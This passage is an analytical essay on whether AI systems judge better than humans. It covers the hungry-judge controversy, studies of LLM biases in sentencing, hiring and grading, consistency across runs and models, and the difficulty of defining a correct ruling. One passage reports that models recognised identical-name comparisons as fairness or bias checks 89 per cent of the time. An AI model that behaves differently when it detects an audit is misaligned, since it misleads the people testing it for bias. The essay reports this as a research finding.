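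### The burden of proof

People who propose changing how courts decide cases normally have to show that the change is an improvement. The hungry judge finding weakens that expectation. Chatziathanasiou observes that any intervention that makes decisions more rational seems legitimate and even urgent when compared with a court where freedom depends on the lunch hour. Sceptics then have to prove that the AI is worse, often without access to the system or its data.

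Arbel and Hoffman make a mild version of this move. After listing the influences on human judges, they write that it is "not obvious" that AI adds more error or variance to an already imperfect system. That is true, but it is also not obvious that AI adds less. When nobody has measured both humans and AI, the answer depends on who has the burden of proof. They are right to ask "compared to what", but answering requires measuring how human judges perform as well as pointing out that they are fallible.

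The present system needs scrutiny too. Wrongly refusing a prisoner parole does the same harm whether a board or a program makes the decision, and a sceptic who demands a perfect program while accepting any number of human mistakes also misplaces the burden of proof. But a ministry that wants to buy a system can test it on past cases and publish the results before buying it, which a defendant or an outside critic usually cannot do.

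### Trust in the courts

Courts have no army and depend on the public to accept their rulings. Chatziathanasiou argues that trust in courts helps protect judges' independence, which is under pressure in many countries, and that nobody should damage that trust without reliable evidence. In April 2018 the far-right party Alternative for Germany cited the hungry-judge study in a Facebook post, treating the supposed harshness of hungry judges as an advantage. The party called for a "diet" for judges, meaning less funding, and for harsher sentences in place of what it called "cuddle justice".

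This example shows that politicians can exploit the study, but not that anyone lost trust in the courts as a result, which Chatziathanasiou does not measure. A loss of trust is also not always harmful. The finding of racial disparities in New York's bail decisions may also lower people's trust, and the public ought to know about it. A loss of trust based on an exaggeration is objectionable because the courts cannot regain that trust by correcting a fault they may not have.

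### Defences of citing the study

Citing the hungry judge can distort an argument even when it is meant only as an illustration, because it gives a false impression of the effect's size. A reader who remembers that parole fell from 65 per cent to nearly nothing will keep that picture in mind through the rest of the argument, whatever the writer intended. A writer who says that nothing depends on the example also concedes that the argument must be just as strong without it. Some arguments would be. Arbel and Hoffman could delete their list of influences on judges and lose little, because they also compared people and models directly. A writer who wants a vivid example could use the defendant in the sentencing experiment who received 3 years from one judge and 20 from another.

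A more substantial defence is that other human biases are real, so the conclusion stands. Anyone who argues this gives up the parole study as evidence and relies on the rest, which is reasonable. The other evidence supports premise 1, but it does not establish the conclusion. Before giving their examples, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that research on judges and jurors is far from a direct estimate of human error in prediction. Much of it comes from experiments with invented cases, and a list of ten biases cannot be added up to an error rate. Relying on other biases also changes what the AI has to be good at. A program does not get hungry, but researchers have to test whether it is racially biased or swayed by irrelevant numbers.

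The last defence is that the AI may be better whatever the study shows. This is correct, but it concedes more than the other defences because it abandons the argument from human bias. If a fair test finds that the AI makes fewer errors, it does not matter whether the judges erred from hunger, prejudice or bad luck. Arbel and Hoffman ran a test of this kind. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked people and LLMs to predict it from the remaining text. Lay readers were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59 per cent of the time and the models 88 per cent of the time. However, the result covers only one task, and Arbel and Hoffman say that it does not support letting models draft judges' decisions. In criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that direct comparisons between judges and algorithms have given mixed results. This defence therefore needs a test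 of the particular system on the particular task.

### The opposite mistake

Opponents of automation can also misuse the dispute. Critics of the parole study gave good reasons to doubt its estimate of one influence on two boards, but that does not show that judges are unbiased. Chatziathanasiou, who rejects the effect altogether, regards the research on how ideology affects US Supreme Court judges as robust. Chatziathanasiou also cites a 2019 study by Cohen and Yang, which found that judges appointed by Republican presidents gave Black defendants longer sentences than similar non-Black defendants. An opponent of AI who tells readers about the disputes over hungry judges and sleepy Mondays, but leaves out findings like these, is also selecting evidence to suit a conclusion.

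Rejecting the hunger effect does not show that AI is worse than human judges, either. In the ministry's calculation, the rejection removes the allowance for hunger and leaves the 10 per cent error rate that sound evidence had already established. The AI does worse than that because it errs in 18 per cent of cases. A system that erred in 6 per cent would do better than the judges by 4 points, even without the hunger effect.

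## Whether AI systems are free of the biases they are meant to remove

Premise 3 of the argument from human bias is that the AI lacks the bias and has nothing as bad in its place. The first half is plainly true for extraneous factors such as hunger or a football team's results, which do not affect software. It is less obviously true for factors that can appear in writing. An LLM works from all the text it receives, and a case file contains much that should not affect the decision, such as a name, a stray number or the order of two accounts. Researchers have therefore given AI models the tests that psychologists devised for people.

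### Irrelevant numbers

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) adapted the dice experiment on German lawyers for Jev. Jev is a decision model, which returns a probability for each of several fixed answers instead of writing text. The researchers gave Jev a shoplifting case and the total of two dice, and asked for a sentence between three and nine months. Across 500 runs for each total, the average sentence was 6.25 months after a three and 6.55 months after a nine. This gap of 0.3 months is about an eighth of the 2.5 months found for the lawyers.

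The comparison makes Jev look a little better than it should. The lawyers had to compare the sentence with the dice total, which made them think about the number, while Jev was only given it. Jev's answers were also very uncertain, and any model that spreads its probabilities evenly between three and nine will average about six, regardless of the dice roll.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked several models fifty factual questions. The prompts included a number well above or below the true answer and described it as the output of a random-number generator. Jhang used an index on which 0 means the number had no influence and 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to it. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 0.95, while the larger gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04. The recent models GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scored low.

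However, results on trivia questions may not predict how a model would behave in court, because a model that has learned the answer can recall it without relying on an irrelevant number. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that irrelevant numbers had no effect on gpt-oss-120b's estimates of real facts but almost entirely determined its estimates of invented quantities. Bose points out that relying on the only number available can be rational. But a prison sentence is more like the invented quantities, since there is no fact to recall.

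Newer models can be more easily swayed by a misleading prompt than older ones. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) asked models to find errors in passages, using prompts that understated how many there were. On an index of sensitivity to the false count, GPT-5.4 scored 1.93 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.75, while Gemini 3.1 scored 0.12.

### Framing, prestige and sympathy

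In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 management scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in an irrelevant feature, such as whether the text described an outcome as a gain or a loss. Of the six biases tested, only anchoring went in the same direction as in people. The anchoring effect had a Cohen's d of 1.89, close to the 1.96 that Lakens thought impossible for an effect of hunger, but this figure comes from five scenarios. For four of the other biases, the models' answers tended to move the opposite way from people's, although only the reversal for framing was statistically reliable. A model with a reversed bias still gives an answer that depends on the wording.

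Some of these models can reason at length before they answer, but Kraishan found no sign that this reduced the bias. In GPT-5.1, the irrelevant feature moved answers by 24 per cent of the scale without reasoning and by 30 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures include some random variation, because Kraishan averaged the size of the shifts regardless of their direction.

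Tests of AI on legal judgments have had mixed results. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for sympathy towards victims and for the halo effect, in which one impressive trait influences judgments of unrelated ones.

| Irrelevant difference | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
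| A woman is a victim of minor damage (rating of her moral character, nine-point scale) | 0.5 points higher | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher |
| The company accused of discrimination is prestigious (compensation) | 3 times as much | 1.6 to 3 times as much |
| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist (sentence) | 8 months longer | 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
| The expert witness comes from a state university, not Yale (likelihood of a death sentence, ten-point scale) | 1.5 points higher | 0.1 to 0.6 points higher |

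On these figures, the models did better than people on the expert's credentials, mostly better on the company's prestige, and the same or worse on sympathy for the victim. But Liu used one scenario for each comparison and ten valid runs per version, and took the human figures from other studies with different materials. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers in the last two tests.

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), 20 LLMs played jurors in controversial criminal cases. Like human jurors, they stuck to early impressions and reached verdicts that followed ideology or affinity. The researchers had given the models juror profiles to act out, so some of this behavior may be successful role-play.

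Models more clearly outperform people at avoiding the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. A juror makes this mistake when they find a detailed story more probable than one part of it. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which people made the mistake in 58.5 per cent of judgments and GPT-5 in 18.8 per cent.

### Names that signal race or sex

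There is much more evidence on hiring. In a field experiment, economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 big American firms. The firms called back applicants with distinctively white names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) followed that design with 14 LLMs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for their names.

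GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. An employer who switched to one of these later models to escape the old bias could therefore have introduced a bias of similar size in the opposite direction.

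The newest systems seem closer to neutral. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants received ratings about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that may reflect a small real advantage or chance.

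When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect about as large as any racial difference, or larger. An employer who checked only for racial bias would miss this effect, which could decide who gets the last interview.

Jev also did well. Imperatrice and colleagues asked it to recommend an opening price for a car and varied the buyer's name, race and sex across 25,000 responses. The average prices for the six groups differed by about $20 at most, on a price of roughly $29,500.

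### Models that grade other models

AI companies use LLMs to grade other LLMs' answers because people are slow and expensive. The task resembles marking essays or choosing between two arguments, and researchers have closely studied the biases LLMs show when doing it.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, asked seven LLMs to judge pairs of answers, then changed something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. Swapping the order changed 37 of every 100 verdicts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 by GPT-4o, the two models from 2024, beyond the changes that occur when a model sees the same prompt again. For the five models from 2026, the figure was at most 6. Position bias, once the best-known fault of LLM graders, has almost disappeared from these newer models, but all eight decision models the researchers tested still had it.

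Other faults remain. In one set of tests where both answers were correct but one was clearer, the five 2026 models picked the clearer answer 94 to 98 per cent of the time. That fell to 77 to 84 per cent after the researchers added padding or an emotional tone to one of the answers. Some of this drop may reflect sound judgment, because rewriting a clear answer in an angry voice can make it less clear.

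Formatting also influences AI judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, which adds headings, bold type and bullet points. On an index where 0 means no preference, four of the five models scored between 0.40 and 0.76 in favour of markdown, while GPT-4o scored 0.10. Position bias never exceeded 0.04. Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones. In a small check of whether markdown is easier to read, with two people and 30 pairs, the people chose markdown 57 per cent of the time, while four of the five models chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time.

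LLM graders also tend to prefer their own output. This bias is hard to measure because a model's own text may be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Yang and colleagues, who dealt with this problem by using pairs of answers of equal quality. Across 20 models, the more capable ones did not favour their own answers any less. The bias could matter in hiring, for example, if job applicants write their cover letters with the same model that an employer uses to score the letters.

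### Variation between runs, prompts and models

The case for AI is stronger on noise. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Across six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, the models' decisions varied far less than the people's. The models were also much more rigid. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had already found GPT-4o to be rigid.

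Two other comparisons had similar results. One is the Haifa experiment with retired judges, published as *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026). In the other, Arbel and Hoffman found that people disagreed with one another much more than models did, even across different model families and prompts.

If a court used one model for every case, a defendant's outcome would no longer depend on which judge they drew. That is a gain, but it does not show that a model is more consistent than an individual judge. Running one model many times is like having one judge decide the same case many times, which the older sentencing experiments did not measure.

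A model's consistency depends on the question. When Lukassen and colleagues sent the 2026 models the same pair of everyday answers twice, the models repeated 91 to 98 per cent of their verdicts. Open-ended amounts vary more. In Liu's discrimination case, Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing a question's format could completely alter a model's reading of a legal text.

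The choice of model also affects the outcome. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, three members of Kleros, a dispute-resolution platform that uses panels of online jurors, describe a test on 99 real disputes between customers and a cryptocurrency exchange. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human jurors' results. The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, decided 11 cases differently, 10 of them in the exchange's favour. In its reasoning, it placed a stricter burden of proof on the customer. The exchange's success rate rose from 86 to 95 per cent, although the rules and evidence were the same.

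### When one model decides every case

A bias does more harm when every decision-maker shares it. Human judges have different biases, so some of their errors cancel out across a court system, and a defendant who gets a harsh judge may get a more lenient one on appeal. If a single model decides every case, its bias affects all of them, and an appeal to the same model is likely to repeat the mistake.

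Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30 per cent of a certain group of qualified applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.3 to the power of ten, or about six in a million. If all ten use one program that makes the same decision every time, 30 per cent of the group are rejected everywhere. Applicants get three wrongful rejections on average either way, but with the shared program some get ten and the others none. Real employers share some prejudices, so the actual difference is smaller.

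Gao and colleagues report that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from one supplier, Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, though the ruling does not establish that they did.

The Kleros writers, whose company sells decisions by panel, suggest using several models together. This would help with biases that differ between models, such as how readily they side with a customer, but less with the errors they share, of which there seem to be many. Lukassen and colleagues found that decision models and LLMs changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. They also cite a grading study in which LLMs repeated about 96 per cent of the wrong answers that Jev had given most confidently.

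### Measuring and correcting a model's bias

A model's bias is much easier to measure than a person's. A judge shown the same defendant twice under different names would likely notice. Arnold and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of cases to estimate the racial disparity in New York judges' bail decisions. With an LLM, a researcher can change the name, rerun the file in a fresh session and compare the answers. Lukassen and colleagues say that repeating their tests on a later model would cost a few dollars.

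Some corrections are simple. If a decision model favours the first answer, the user can ask in both orders and average the two probabilities. Each answer comes first once, so the advantage cancels out. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, this doubled the number of queries and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. Kraishan found that telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, although five are too few to rule out chance.

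Asking a model to be less biased does not reliably work. In *CogBias* (2026), debiasing instructions raised three models' average accuracy on framing problems from 17.7 to 24.3 per cent but lowered it on halo-effect problems from 57.9 to 44.6 per cent. Removing names from files can still leave clues to a person's ethnic background. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), Chen and Xiao gave nine models résumés with identical language skills and only indirect or written cues to ethnic background, such as community work and interests. The models identified the intended background about 76 per cent of the time.

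An employer or a court can therefore test premise 3 before buying a system, which is a strong point in favour of AI. But the test covers only the biases somebody thought to look for, and the buyer has to repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Fragile findings about AI bias

Research on AI bias has weaknesses similar to those of the research on hungry judges. A model's training data may include a famous experiment and its results. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a classic problem on the conjunction fallacy, and it answered correctly in all 500 runs. When they changed the details but kept the logic, it was wrong in all 500. On 30 further versions, it was wrong 54 per cent of the time. A researcher who had used only one of the first two problems would have concluded that the model either never or always commits the fallacy. Running that problem 500 times would not have prevented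 the mistake, because repeating one question gives no information about other questions.

Familiarity with an experiment can also produce a bias that would not otherwise appear. Bose re-created a well-known conformity experiment in which actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant speaks. When the prompt described this as a routine task, gpt-oss-120b never followed the group. When the prompt named the experiment, the model followed the group 83 per cent of the time, sometimes after stating the correct length. It may have been imitating a typical participant.

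The design of a test can also create an apparent bias. Chen and Xiao made models choose one résumé from each pair, with no ties allowed. Against an Anglo comparator, this produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination. Once they allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94 per cent of pairs equal, and the disparity disappeared. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 points when the wording of the instructions changed, but the two groups had different applications. When they used the same applications for both groups, the difference was 0.01.

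People also keep citing results from older models after newer ones have replaced them. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing LLM applications, still puts position bias at 5 to 15 per cent, although Lukassen and colleagues found at most 6 per cent in the LLMs of 2026. Citing GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white names as a fact about AI today is much the same mistake as citing the hungry judge finding as a fact about courts.

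Results that show little bias need the same scrutiny. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports almost perfect scores for demographic neutrality, but its questions were not designed to provoke bias. Models can also identify a request as a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a check for fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore relied on rankings in which the candidates' qualifications also varied, because only 2 per cent of answers about those rankings mentioned such a check. An employer who wants to know how a model treats real applicants needs this second kind of test.

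## What counts as a correct judgment

A test for bias doesn't require knowing the right answer. If two job applicants differ only in their names, they should get the same score, whatever that score ought to be. But a claim that an AI system judges better than a person requires a correct answer to compare them against, and lawyers disagree about what makes a ruling correct. In both of Posner and Saran's experiments, the AI followed the law more closely than federal judges did, but it is unclear whether that made it the better judge.

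### The war-crimes appeal

The first experiment, *Judge AI* (2025), repeats one from Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). In that study, 32 US federal judges (31 in later papers) each spent 55 minutes on an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The briefs raised one simple issue of law. Each judge received one of four versions, which differed in whether an earlier decision supported the lower court's ruling or went against it, and in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic or unsympathetic. How sympathetic the defendant seemed had no bearing on the legal issue.

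The precedent had no detectable effect on whether the judges upheld the lower court's ruling, but the rate at which they upheld it differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would influence the judges more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other points of law and policy, but did not mention the defendant's character.

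*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports that 91 students at elite American law schools responded to the precedent and not to the defendant, the reverse of what judges did when given the same appeal.

GPT-4o behaved like the students, and Posner and Saran could not make it act like a human judge. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude wrote and they lightly edited, they describe asking the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran call it a formalist judge, one who applies legal rules strictly and leaves other considerations aside.

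GPT-4o may not have handled the precedent correctly, however. Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, and a court can have good reason to give a weak precedent little weight. A model that relied on it heavily may have gone further than the law required. The American judges were not unusual, either. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from seven countries, including France, India and China, and also found no effect of precedent.

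### The car accident

The second experiment used a more technical question. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied in an invented but realistic lawsuit over a car accident. Some judges sat as a court in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Lawyers call this a rule because it leaves the judge little to weigh. The others sat as a court in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. This is a standard because the judge has to weigh several connections, such as where the accident happened and where the parties live.

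The accident took place in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the other way round. Wyoming's rule therefore selected one state's law, and South Dakota's standard, as usually read, selected the other's. The researchers also varied which party was more sympathetic.

Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. Sympathy made no difference this time. In the version published in 2024, they report that judges followed the law about 77 per cent of the time under the rule and less than half of the time under the standard. In a 2023 summary, they add that judges who should have applied the standard tended to apply the older accident-state rule instead, and that both groups leaned somewhat towards the plaintiff.

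Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). The model followed the law in every test, compared with 52 per cent for the judges. (If the two groups of judges were about equal in size, 77 per cent under the rule and 52 per cent overall would mean only about 27 per cent under the standard. That would be strong evidence of a difference between rule and standard, not weak evidence, so the two articles probably count some rulings differently.)

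Posner and Saran define an error as a departure from the law, as Klerman and Spamann did. They accept that some departures may be legitimate, since a standard leaves room for discretion and its most obvious reading is not the only lawful one. The 52 per cent therefore measures how often judges reached the result the researchers regarded as legally correct, and a further argument is needed to show that the other 48 per cent were mistakes.

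### Error or discretion

A Washington Post article, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, says the war-crimes result shows either that human judges are fallible or that they have superior wisdom.

If the judges' departures from the law show fallibility, the judges failed to apply the law as they were supposed to, through carelessness or because an extraneous factor swayed them. That would support premise 1 of the argument from human bias, at least if "bias" includes inconsistency, and an AI that always follows the law would be an improvement. If the departures show wisdom, experienced judges recognise when applying the law strictly would be unjust and depart from it on purpose. In its summary, Claude takes the second view and treats such departures as an essential part of judging. Posner defended a similar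 view in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he pointed out that the AI decided as law students do, and asked whether the audience would want law students to be judges.

The model resembled students on one simple point of law, but that does not show it was wrong. Students can be right about that point even though they would make poor judges for many reasons, such as never having run a trial.

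The experiments give some support to each reading. The judges in the war-crimes appeal may have been merciful on purpose, but then one would expect their reasons to defend the mercy. They did not, which suggests that the judges either did not notice the influence or did not think they could justify it. In the car-accident case, sympathy had no effect, so mercy towards the more sympathetic party cannot explain why judges departed from the law. Discretion could explain why they departed from South Dakota's standard, although falling back on an older rule looks more like habit than like weighing the facts carefully. Discretion is a poor explanation for departing from Wyoming's rule almost a quarter of the time. Posner also mentioned in the lecture that some judges in this experiment made factual or legal errors, which do not count as wise discretion.

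Researchers could separate the two readings more directly. They could show judges the law they had departed from and ask whether they wanted to change their ruling. A judge who had made a mistake would probably correct it, while one who had used discretion would defend it. Researchers could also check whether different judges depart from the law in the same cases. Careless errors should be spread more or less at random, while considered exceptions should cluster where the strict result is hardest to accept. But clustering could also come from a shared prejudice, so a panel of senior judges with plenty of time could review the rulings without knowing whether a judge, a student or a model had made them.

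If discretion is part of good judging, a good judge has to weigh the law against fairness in the particular case. Katz and Zamir found that people do this and LLMs do not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking them to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. Whoever writes the instructions for such a model therefore settles most of the dispute about what a correct ruling is.

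A model can also be perfectly consistent about a question that has no agreed answer. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test of five AI systems on whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity arises and they can fully compensate the other party. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. Judging either model right or wrong requires taking a side in an old argument about whether a contract is a promise to perform or a choice between performing and paying.

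### The ordinary meaning of words

Some lawyers hope to avoid such arguments by giving the AI a more factual task. In 2024 the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and suggested that LLMs might help judges decide what words ordinarily mean. The suggestion appeals to textualists, who hold that judges should apply a law according to the ordinary meaning its words had when lawmakers passed it. Judges might be able to find that meaning using a model trained on a great deal of everyday writing, which would leave less room for their own preferences.

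Pruss and Allen (2025) reject this claim in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. They argue that even if a model could predict very accurately what most people would say, judging would not become objective.

Pruss and Allen first argue that using a model moves the subjective choices instead of removing them. Someone has to decide how much context to put in the prompt, and that decision can settle the outcome. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), US Supreme Court justices who all professed textualism disagreed about whether a 1964 ban on discrimination because of sex protects gay and transgender employees. They disagreed partly about whether the social attitudes of 1964 were relevant context, and using a model would not resolve that question. Pruss and Allen concede that rulings would become more consistent if every judge used the same model and the same prompt. But the people who designed the model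 and wrote the prompt would then make the subjective choices, and litigants could hardly see those choices.

Pruss and Allen argue next that there is no ground truth for the model to match. Their example is a study by Engel and McAdams of a well-known legal puzzle about whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers a bicycle, an ambulance or a pushchair. Engel and McAdams tried several prompts on a GPT model and settled on one that asked how many participants in an earlier survey would have called each object a vehicle. The answers came close to the survey's results, which Engel and McAdams took as a sign that the model could find ordinary meaning. Pruss and Allen reply that Engel and McAdams picked the answer they considered correct and then adjusted the prompt until the model reproduced it. The survey is also not quite what textualists are looking for, because they define ordinary meaning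 by what a reasonable reader would understand. That reader is imaginary, and deciding what is reasonable involves a value judgment.

Finally, Pruss and Allen object that even a perfect poll would have no authority to decide a case. It would replace a court's ruling with the majority's opinion, including the majority's prejudices.

The second argument most weakens the claim that an AI reads a law more accurately than a judge, because a reading can be accurate only if there is a correct answer to compare it with. The first argument is less decisive because it shows that some discretion remains, but not how much. A judge who publishes the prompt and the answers lets the losing side rerun the query with different wording, which nobody can do with a judge's intuition. Newsom makes a similar point about well-documented queries. The value of that openness depends on how stable the answers are, and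 earlier research found that changing a question's format can reverse a model's reading of a legal text.

The same problem affects other legal terms. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports how chatbots' judgments about what a reasonable person would think or do compared with people's. The chatbots did well in some areas and showed worrying tendencies in others. Even complete agreement would show only that the chatbots can predict what people consider reasonable.

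### Selective labels

Some judgments rest on a prediction that later events can confirm or refute. A court finds out whether a defendant released on bail returns to court and avoids rearrest, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are known only for cases decided one way. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail to explain why this makes algorithms hard to evaluate: judges choose whom to release, so the released defendants are not a random sample.

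Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 12 of them reoffend, a rate of 20 per cent. An algorithm would also release 60. The judge released 45 of the same people, of whom 6 reoffended, and jailed the other 15. The algorithm's rate depends on what those 15 would have done if released.

| Number of the 15 who would have reoffended | Reoffenders among the algorithm's 60 | Algorithm's rate | Judge's rate |
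|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 8 | 13% | 20% |
| 6 | 12 | 20% | 20% |
| 9 | 15 | 25% | 20% |
| 15 | 21 | 35% | 20% |

The algorithm would release 45 of the 60 people the judge released, and would swap the other 15 for 15 whom the judge jailed. Of the judge's 60, 12 reoffended. Six of them were among the shared 45, so the other 6 were among the 15 whom the algorithm would have jailed. The algorithm therefore does better only if fewer than 6 of the 15 people it would release in their place would have reoffended.

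If a test counts only the 45 people whose outcomes are known, 13 per cent of whom reoffended, it assumes that the 15 jailed people would have reoffended at the same rate (2 out of 15 is also 13 per cent). On that assumption, the algorithm beats the judge. The assumption is reasonable if the judge decided on the same information as the algorithm, but judges also see things that no database records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. If the judge jailed those 15 because of something alarming at the hearing, the number who would have reoffended could easily be 9, and the algorithm would be worse than the judge.

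### Using judges who differ in leniency

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) avoids part of this problem by using New York City bail records, in which defendants were assigned to judges almost at random. Arnold and colleagues later used the same feature to measure racial disparities.

1. Lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and strict judges release 80 of every 100 similar defendants.
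2. Of the lenient judges' 90, suppose 18 miss their court dates. Of the strict judges' 80, 15 do. By jailing ten more people, the strict judges prevented three missed dates.
3. The algorithm now starts with the lenient judges' 90 and jails the ten it considers most risky. Suppose seven of those ten had in fact missed court.
4. The algorithm is left with 80 released defendants, of whom 11 missed court. It has jailed as many people as the strict judges and prevented seven missed dates instead of three.

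The algorithm chooses only among people whom the lenient judges released, so no step requires a guess about anyone who was in jail. This also limits the comparison, which shows whether an algorithm could pick the next ten people to jail better than strict judges do, but not whether it could safely release people whom even lenient judges jail.

To estimate what would happen if an algorithm replaced all the judges' decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues had to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved from the behaviour of similar defendants who went free. Their simulations suggested that an algorithm could cut crime, which in this analysis mainly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. Supporters of automation usually quote these figures, which depend more on the estimates for jailed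 defendants than the comparison of lenient and strict judges does.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, to see where judges went wrong. They concluded that a key problem was that judges treated noise as useful information.

Such a comparison is unfair if the judges were pursuing goals the algorithm wasn't given. An algorithm trained to predict missed court dates might release a man who will certainly appear for trial but is likely to attack his wife in the meantime. Jailing him would count as a mistake by the algorithm's measure, even though it is the better decision. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. But they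 could check only the goals they had data on, which left out others a judge may have, such as sparing a defendant from losing a job or keeping a mother with her children.

### Separating mistakes from other goals

When a judge and an algorithm disagree, the judge may be predicting badly, may know something the algorithm does not, or may have a different goal. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), the economist Ashesh Rambachan worked out when court records can prove that a judge is predicting badly. Rambachan tests whether accurate predictions could explain the judge's decisions, even allowing for private information and a range of possible goals.

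Suppose a strict judge releases many younger defendants, 40 per cent of whom miss court, but jails 50 of every 100 older ones. Nobody knows how many of those 50 would have missed court, but more lenient judges, who received similar defendants by chance, released 95 of every 100 older defendants, and only 10 missed court. Even if the other 5 would all have missed it, at most 15 of every 100 older defendants would miss court if released. So at most 15 of the 50 whom the strict judge jailed, or 30 per cent, would have missed court. The strict judge therefore jailed older defendants who were, on average, less likely to miss court than the younger ones the judge released.

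If the judge cares about age only as a sign of risk, no accurate predictor would decide this way, whatever the judge saw at the hearing. But if the judge thinks young people deserve a second chance, the same decisions may not be mistakes. The data cannot show which goals a judge should be allowed to have, so a researcher has to state the goals first, and a critic can then dispute them.

Rambachan applied this approach to New York's bail judges and estimated that at least 20 per cent made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, and that an algorithm would do better than the judges where those mistakes occurred. The other judges may also have predicted badly in ways that the records cannot prove. This result is still more useful for premise 1 than the general claim that judges are fallible, and it suggests replacing or correcting particular decisions rather than judges in general.

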